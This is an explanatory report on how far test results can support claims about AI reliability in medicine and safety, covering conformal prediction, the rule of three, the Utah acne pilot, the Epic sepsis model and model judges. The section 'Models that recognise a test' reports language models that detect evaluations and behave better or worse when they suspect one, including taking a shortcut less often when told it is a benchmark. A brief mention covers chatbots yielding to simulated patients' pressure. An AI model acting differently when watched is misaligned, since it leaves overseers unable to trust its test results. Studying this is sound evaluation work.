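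*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators use a different statistical tool, RoMA. It runs the model on randomly changed copies of an input and records, for each copy, the model's highest confidence in any wrong label. It then fits a normal curve to these values to estimate how often a random change would cause an error. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. However, RoMA does not rule out a harmful change that an attacker might choose. It also relies on the confidence values following a normal curve, possibly after a transformation, and they don't always do so.

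### Conformal prediction, step by step

A clinician cannot learn from a robustness certificate whether the label is right. Conformal prediction addresses that question more directly, using past cases with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version.

Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of heart attack, pneumonia and acid reflux for each patient with chest pain. The hospital collects *n* = 99 calibration cases, which are past patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records the developers did not use in training. The hospital wants the set to miss the right diagnosis at most 10 percent of the time, so α = 0.1.

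1. For each calibration case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia for whom the model gave pneumonia 0.7 gets a score of 0.3.
2. Sort the scores and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.75, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25.

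| New patient | Heart attack | Pneumonia | Reflux | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | pneumonia |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | reflux, heart attack |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | all three |

For the second patient, an ordinary classifier would return "reflux" and the doctor might never learn that a heart attack was the next candidate.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the order in which the 100 patients arrived does not affect the probabilities. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis.

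The coverage guarantee holds even for a worthless model, but its sets are too large to be useful. The guarantee also holds when there is too little calibration data. With eight calibration cases, for example, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the method returns every label for every patient.

### An average over patients

Coverage of 90 percent is an average over many patients. If one chest-pain patient in ten is having a heart attack, the prediction sets could omit "heart attack" for every one of them, include the correct diagnosis for everyone else, and still reach 90 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

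Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for someone exactly like them. Barber and her co-authors restate earlier proofs that no useful method can give this guarantee without assumptions about the data. For a numerical prediction, such as the change in blood pressure after a drug, the predicted range would have to be infinitely wide on average. When the measurements are continuous, almost certainly nobody in the past data has exactly this patient's values, so the data cannot rule out different outcomes for patients with those values.

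Barber and her co-authors also tried a weaker demand, 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to cover 99.5 percent of patients overall. Even if the missed 0.5 percent all fall in one such subgroup, they make up at most 5 percent of it. The resulting ranges are very wide, but they proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

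*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that applied papers sometimes misdescribe the guarantee as "personalized" or "individualized". A multiple sclerosis study has the misleading title *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*. The model's developers calibrated it on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients and found that the error rate closely matched the chosen level. This is good evidence about the average error rate, but it does not show that the rate holds for any one patient.

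The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration cases, but a hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for months. Under Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, calibrating on 99 cases gives long-run coverage between about 83 and 95 percent in 19 calibrations out of 20. They recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88 and 92 percent.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with nine possible labels and a coverage target of 90 percent. With ten calibration cases, 19 percent of calibrations gave coverage below 85 percent. The shortfall disappeared with 200 cases. The theory predicts about 20 percent for ten cases, because the cut-off is then the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that all ten come from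 the lowest 85 percent of scores is 0.85¹⁰.

### Repairs and their limits

Hospitals can calibrate each group of patients separately, which restores the guarantee within each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which this kept coverage steady across demographic groups. But the hospital has to define the groups in advance, and each group needs enough cases. If a tenth of the 99 chest-pain patients are under 25, the hospital has about ten calibration cases for them and faces the problem that Kladny and his co-authors found.

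Calibrating each diagnosis separately would prevent the sets from always leaving out heart attacks. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this for Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, using a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. Rare diagnoses are again a problem, because at 90 percent coverage, a hospital with fewer than nine confirmed heart attacks would have to include "heart attack" in every patient's set.

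A different score can also help. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) report in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* that a standard method tuned to keep prediction sets small on average can hide severe failures on difficult images, so they tune it for the worst case instead. Such changes may spread errors more evenly, but they cannot provide the individual guarantee that Barber and her co-authors rule out.

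These guarantees do not hold unless the new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A distribution shift, such as a flu season or a move to another hospital, can push coverage well below 90 percent without visibly changing the sets. Hullman and her co-authors describe two kinds of repair. One gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients, which requires knowing how the population has changed. The other adjusts the cut-off after each observed miss, which works only if the true diagnoses arrive soon enough. Emergency department staff never learn the true diagnoses of many patients who go home.

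### Uses in clinics and with language models

Clinical use started slowly. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review that left out image analysis, found only 14 relevant papers in April 2021. The 2026 liver disease study describes the method as still little used in risk models that use tables of patient data.

Recent projects go beyond sets of diagnoses. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* applies a related method to lung cancer screening, where users can choose a stricter guarantee if they accept more false alarms. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents a prototype display for doctors who treat a common type of lung cancer. If a set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the measurements are not enough to tell which is right, and the paper sensibly advises the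 doctor to monitor the patient more closely or order more tests instead of changing the treatment.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies conformal prediction to language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers prompt the model to answer with a single option and compute scores from the numbers it assigns to all the options. For GPT models with secret weights, they use the probabilities that the provider makes available. They calibrate on 30 percent of each dataset and aim for 90 percent coverage. The method works because each question lists every possible answer. A discharge letter has no such list, so developers would first have to define what counts as an error and collect letters that clinicians had already marked.

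Achieving coverage can also make the answers less useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* likewise warns that the sets can be impractically large.

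### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

A doctor who receives the set "reflux, heart attack" still has to choose what to do. Hullman and her co-authors note that a set does not show which of its labels is more likely, so there is no single correct way to use it. Some people make their own judgment first and check whether the set contains it, while others consider only the labels in the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best choice for someone who wants to limit expected loss in the worst case the coverage allows. That caution suits a possible heart attack, but applying it to every minor complaint would lead to many unnecessary tests.

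The largest experiments tested members of the public. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set with the same coverage as the three-label lists. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-label lists on all three tasks. On emotions, for example, they were right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent. The sets did not consistently save time. The model's first choice was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it was right 67.2 percent of the time.

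*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested 600 people on a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. On easy images that differed from the model's training data, people who saw only the model's first choice and its confidence were right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who saw prediction sets. On hard images that differed from the training data, people did best with the sets, even though the sets contained at least 30 labels on average. On hard images that resembled the training data, people with smaller sets were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people with larger sets.

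There is less evidence about professionals. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either a single suggestion or a set of suggestions for reading electrocardiograms. Those given sets were more accurate, especially on complex cases. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. The results are encouraging, but the researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" design, meaning they staged the advice to look as if it came from a working system. The experiment therefore tested the format, not whether a real conformal predictor would produce equally helpful sets.

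A list of possibilities can also mislead experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) ran a randomized experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments with different formats of advice from a language model. According to a summary of the results, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. Those lists had no coverage guarantee, so the result is not direct evidence against conformal sets. But a clinician may not notice the difference between a conformal set and an ordinary list on a screen, so a hospital that introduces conformal sets would need to test them with its own staff.

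## How many tests are needed to support a claim

The number of cases a hospital needs when it tests an AI tool on its own patients depends mostly on how low an error rate it wants to claim. Suppose the tool has a fixed probability *p* of failing on each case, regardless of its results on the others. The probability that it passes all *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

### The rule of three

A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. To claim something with 95 percent confidence, the tester looks for the values of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5 percent of the time:

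(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05.

Taking logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) < ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, so the condition is roughly *p* > 3/*n*. After *n* tests with no failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean tests. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number rises to 46,000. Any failure during the test also raises it:

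| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Tests needed to claim at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of tests, *n*, in advance and report every set of *n* tests. A system with a failure rate of 3/*n* has a 5 percent chance of passing a whole set, but a developer who runs 14 sets has a 51 percent chance of getting at least one with no failures.

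Good systems often fail this test too. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI for driverless trains, gives a formula that limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. With both risks set at 5 percent, the formula requires about 315,000 tests here.

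### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

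If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the error rate. After 500 cases without errors, the limit is 0.6 percent. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients. That could mean 600 in all, which would lower the limit only to 0.5 percent.

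The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4 percent and every disagreement counts as an error, the chance of 100 cases without an error is under 2 percent. But two dermatologists may disagree only because they prefer different creams, so anyone calculating an error rate from the reviews has to first decide which disagreements count as errors. Twenty errors in 500 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 5.8 percent.

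The independence assumption is also doubtful. The pilot covers refills as well as first prescriptions, and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts the stages in prescriptions instead of patients. Suppose 500 prescriptions went to 100 patients, five each, and the system made the same choice for a patient every time. There would be only 100 independent tests, and the limit would go back up to 3 percent.

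The calculation also assumes that the system and the mix of patients stay the same. If the company updates the model after the 300th patient, the first 300 cases are evidence about a different system. Another assumption is that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80 percent, 500 cases with no errors found support a limit of 0.75 percent. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that one of the supervising physicians is Nolla Health's chief medical advisor, so the reviews are not fully independent of the company.

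Even a correct limit on the error rate applies only to the average over patients, as does the coverage of a prediction set. If ten of the 500 patients are allergic to an ingredient, ten cases without an error show only that the error rate for such patients is below about 26 percent. Supporting a claim about each group requires a full set of tests for every one of them.

For this pilot, a limit of 0.6 percent may be good enough. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, so most errors should do little harm. But 500 patients are too few to support a claim that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the state is not endorsing the technology, and it provides for sharing data with outside auditors for statistical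 validation.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some claims would take too long to support by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines software whose failure could kill people. In aviation, the usual limit for a function such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, supporting a claim that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

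Butler and Finelli also considered ways to shorten the test. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but they showed that this still requires excessive testing. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult, and showing that joint failures are that rare takes as many tests as supporting the original claim. The same problem arises when a company uses a second AI model to check the first.

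*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how many test miles would support claims about the safety of self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and the company would have to start again if it changed the software. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars were no worse on injuries.

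### Certifying an acceptable failure rate

Levy and Perl argue that AI regulation needs numerical limits like those in aviation, because neither the EU AI Act nor the main US risk framework specifies how much risk is acceptable. Their certification scheme has two stages. First, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of changes that the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then tests the system against those limits:

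1. Draw *n* random inputs of one kind, such as images of pedestrians, that the network labels correctly.
2. For each input, use RoMA to estimate how often a random change within the permitted range produces a wrong label.
3. Average these *n* probabilities.
4. Add a safety margin. The system gets its certificate if the total is at most δ.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of *n* independent numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than *t* is at most exp(−2*nt*²). At 95 percent confidence, this gives a margin of about √(1.5/*n*).

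With 30,000 inputs, the margin is 0.7 percentage points. Even if the measured average were zero, the certificate could support only a claim that the failure rate is below 0.7 percent, while 30,000 pass/fail tests with no failures support a claim that it is below 0.01 percent. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take 150 million inputs.

The bound is conservative because it must hold for any mixture of numbers between 0 and 1, including an even split between zeros and ones, where the average varies most from sample to sample. When failures are rare, almost all the numbers are close to zero and the average varies much less, but the bound stays the same. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it could lead developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. Developers could avoid some of this waste by using a tighter version from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper, which gives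 the same 3/*n* limit when every result is zero.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. At 99 percent confidence, reducing the simple Hoeffding margin to one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer testing a million images per second would need 73,000 years. The developer would also have to convert a failure rate per image into one per hour. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. The certificate covers only images that the network labels correctly before anyone alters them, so it leaves out the network's mistakes on unaltered images.

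### Failures tied to a rare condition

The limits so far assume that cases occur in use in the same proportions as in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses failures that depend on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. For example, a self-driving car might be tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

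Let ε be the probability that a test drive includes snow. The chance that *m* drives include none is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*m*ε). To find the condition with probability 1 − η, the tester therefore needs about

*m* = ln(1/η)/ε

drives. If one drive in 1,000 is snowy, that means 2,996 drives for a 95 percent chance of meeting snow and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3. It assumes that a single snowy drive reveals the fault. If the car fails on only one snowy drive in ten, the tester needs about ten times as many drives to see a failure.

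Suppose snow occurs on one test drive in 10,000, and the tester makes 1,000 drives. There is a 90 percent chance that none of them is snowy, in which case a car that handles snow perfectly and a car that always fails in snow give identical results. If both pass all 1,000 drives, the rule of three puts each car's failure rate below 0.3 percent. That limit is valid for the test roads, but a customer who always drives in snow would face a failure rate of 0 percent in the first car and 100 percent in the second. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating this customer's risk from such tests has an average error of at least 23 percentage points for one of the two cars.

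The theorem concerns the worst case, and Srivastava notes that it does not show that typical trained models behave this way. The tester in the example could also simply drive the car in snow.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Targeted tests work well for conditions that somebody has thought of. After 3,000 clean drives in snow, the failure rate in snow is below 0.1 percent, even if snow was rare in the ordinary tests. Turning such results into an overall rate requires knowing how common each condition is. Levy and Perl propose a "risk budget", which multiplies the failure probability in each condition by its frequency and adds up the results. If 1 percent of drives are snowy, 600 clean snowy drives limit the contribution from snow to 0.005 percent, half of a one-in-10,000 budget. Showing that failures on ordinary roads stay within the other half still takes about 60,000 clean drives there.

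Wiesbrock shows how misleading unweighted results can be. A classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. With Germany's actual mix of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock recommends listing the conditions of use with their frequencies and subdividing each condition until the failure rate is about the same throughout it, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Testers also cannot target a condition nobody has thought of. In Srivastava's worst case, even a tester who chooses each test based on earlier results has at most an *m*ε chance of finding the fault.

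Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of tests needed. A 95 percent confidence level describes how often a bad system would pass. To calculate the probability that this particular system is bad, the tester also needs a starting estimate. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a program has no fault, and believe that otherwise it fails once in 10,000 cases. By Bayes' theorem, about 7,500 clean tests reduce the probability of a fault from 10 percent to 5 percent. Most of the assurance comes from the initial 90 percent, which needs its own evidence, such as a strict development process. That estimate would be hard to defend for a neural network, which Wiesbrock expects always to make occasional mistakes. If the tester instead starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 500 clean acne prescriptions give only an even chance that the next 500 will all be clean.

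Access to a model's internals sometimes allows a proof that covers every input in a region, including the rare ones. For larger networks, Srivastava considers a probe, a program that reads a network's internal values to detect whether a dangerous condition is active. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time both when the condition is active and when it is not, then under Srivastava's formula a tester needs nearly 62,000 test cases and as many cases from actual use to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. This number does not depend on how rare the condition is in testing, which seems optimistic, because the tester still has to measure how the system behaves when the condition is active. If the tester knows the right answers for the cases from actual use, about 740 of them are enough to estimate the failure rate directly, so a probe is most useful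 when those answers are missing.

Monitoring after release provides real cases in the proportions in which they occur, but some errors will reach users before anyone notices them. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in Utah's earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class. If all 250 were correct, that would limit the error rate for the class to 1.2 percent. Reviewers then check a random sample of about 10 percent. At that rate, reviewing 30,000 cases takes 300,000 renewals, and any single error has a 90 percent chance of going unreviewed.

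Levy and Perl would add an automatic monitor that detects conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and switches the car to the safest available manoeuvre. They would also require a new certificate after every material update, which could be a serious obstacle for products that change often. For example, a service that treats 1,000 patients a month and updates its model monthly would never collect 30,000 cases on a single version.

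## Why good test results may not carry over to decisions

A hospital can run 30,000 tests of an AI tool without a failure and still learn little about how the tool will affect its patients. The patients may differ from the test cases, and the right answer may be unknown for some of them. The program that grades the answers may make mistakes, or a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Even an accurate tool may not change anyone's treatment.

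### One sepsis model in many hospitals

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use. It can be as simple as a disease becoming rarer. Suppose a model raises an alert for 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of patients without it. If the share of patients with sepsis falls from 7 percent to 2 percent, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 31 percent to 11 percent, even though the model has not changed.

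Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Among other measures, they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

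Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and sepsis occurred in only 12 percent of those stays.

The new hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version used antibiotics as an input too, so it could "predict" a diagnosis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The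 two AUCs measure different things, and the Michigan one is closer to what a nurse would want to know.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

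Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up this time. For each system, the researchers also found the score at which the alert would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

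| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Precision at that score | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth. The last column shows the number of patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using these patients' scores, so the study excluded them. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught in Michigan falls from 60 to 42 percent.

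The second version is clearly better, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A test needs reference answers, and often they exist for only some decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Suppose 200 people with irregular incomes applied last year, and loan officers interviewed them and lent to the 50 who seemed most reliable.

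| | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Officers refused | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The bank cannot see the second row. It tests a model that reads only the application form and predicts "will repay" for all 200 applicants. The model is right for 90 percent of the 50 loans with known outcomes, but for only 60 percent of all 200 applicants. If the bank let the model decide, it would expect 20 defaults and get 80, because the officers had used interviews to choose among applicants whom the model cannot tell apart.

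Testing on more past loans would only make the 90 percent figure more precise. If the bank assumes nothing about the people it refused, it knows only that between 45 and 195 of the 200 would repay. To narrow that range, it could lend to a random 30 of the 150 refused applicants and count each of them five times to represent the whole group. About 15 of the 30 would default, and the bank would lose money on those loans.

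In hospitals, treatment decisions can similarly distort a model's test results. Wong, Currey and their co-authors counted a patient as having sepsis only if the staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, which left out untreated cases. If alerts lead staff to treat more patients, the model can then appear to catch a larger share of cases than it does. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model raises an alert for 60. The staff treat all 60, but only 20 of the other 40. The records then contain 80 cases, of which the model caught 60, so its sensitivity appears to be 75 percent instead of 60. Early antibiotics can also make a correct alert look false, because a patient they save from organ failure may never meet the definition of sepsis.

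The researchers point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. This makes it less likely that the new alerts led to extra sepsis labels, but it is not evidence about sepsis that went untreated under both models. A better check would be for physicians to read a random sample of records, including those of patients who had no alert and no treatment. This would be slow, and the physicians would still depend on what the staff wrote down.

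### Language models as judges

Someone has to mark free-text outputs, and clinicians are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on answers that language models and local clinicians gave to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six Rwandan clinicians scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Five language models that had not written any of the answers then scored them on the same criteria.

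A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95 percent probability. The best individual judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 scored more harshly than the clinicians on eight, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored more leniently on eight. A weighted average of several judges was equivalent on five, but that result may be optimistic because the researchers chose the weights to match these same clinicians' scores.

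All the model judges failed at detecting demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score when clinicians found bias in some. Checking only whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of language models averaged 0.53, pairs of clinicians 0.32, and mixed pairs 0.22. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found the same pattern with health chatbots in Indian languages. Two model judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. When a second model judge agrees with the first, a developer therefore learns little about whether either is right.

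The clinicians in Rwanda were not a perfect standard either. They tended to prefer answers by other clinicians, and Williams and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes disagree with them because it is closer to the truth. The model judges worked from a simple prompt, and better prompts or newer models might improve the results. Models are still attractive as judges because even the most expensive one cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

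Narrow questions suit model judges better. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time. Even with narrow questions, it is useful to check agreement on each category separately. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used a panel of three model judges to assess whether chatbots gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. The panel agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about which chatbots gave in. But one physician classed 5 percent of the conversations as avoiding the issue and the other classed 11 percent that way, while the panel classed none.

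A hospital can partly correct for a lenient judge if clinicians mark a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge approves 80 percent of all answers, and the sample shows that it approves 95 percent of good answers and 50 percent of bad ones. If *s* is the true share of good answers, then

0.95*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*) = 0.80,

so *s* is about 67 percent. The size of this correction is realistic. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, a model judge gave GPT-5-Mini's answers 80 percent and human assessors gave them 58 percent. The hospital would need to repeat the sample for each chatbot, because the judge may be more lenient with one than with another.

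### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a system fails as often in use as in testing. A large language model may be able to distinguish the two, unlike a triage classifier that reads six numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of the institute's test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

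If a model might behave better when it suspects a test, the runs in which it mentions being tested are weak evidence about ordinary use. Suppose it mentioned a test in 96 percent of 30,000 runs, none of which showed a failure. Excluding those mentions would leave 1,200 runs and raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.25 percent. Even the higher limit assumes that the model was unaware of the test whenever it did not mention one.

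Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

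A model may behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose made a large difference, and success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false. A tester who knows only that a model suspects a test therefore can't tell whether the result overstates or understates how well the model behaves in real use. Comparing the result with a random sample of the model's real work is slower but more informative.

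### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing does without reference answers by comparing a system's outputs on two versions of the same case. The tester changes a detail that should not matter and requires the same result, or changes one that should matter and requires the result to move in a stated direction. Clinicians and lawyers can write such tests without knowing how the model works. Here are four, for a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes and a contract tool that checks whether a company gave the required 30 days' notice before its contract ended:

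| Tool | Change to the case | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A different patient name | The same label |
| Triage | Oxygen saturation of 88 percent instead of 96 | A label that is at least as urgent |
| Contract | Different company names | The same answer |
| Contract | Notice sent 20 days before the end instead of 40 | "Late" instead of "in time" |

The second test resembles the oxygen rule that a verifier might prove, but a hospital can also run it on models far too large to verify.

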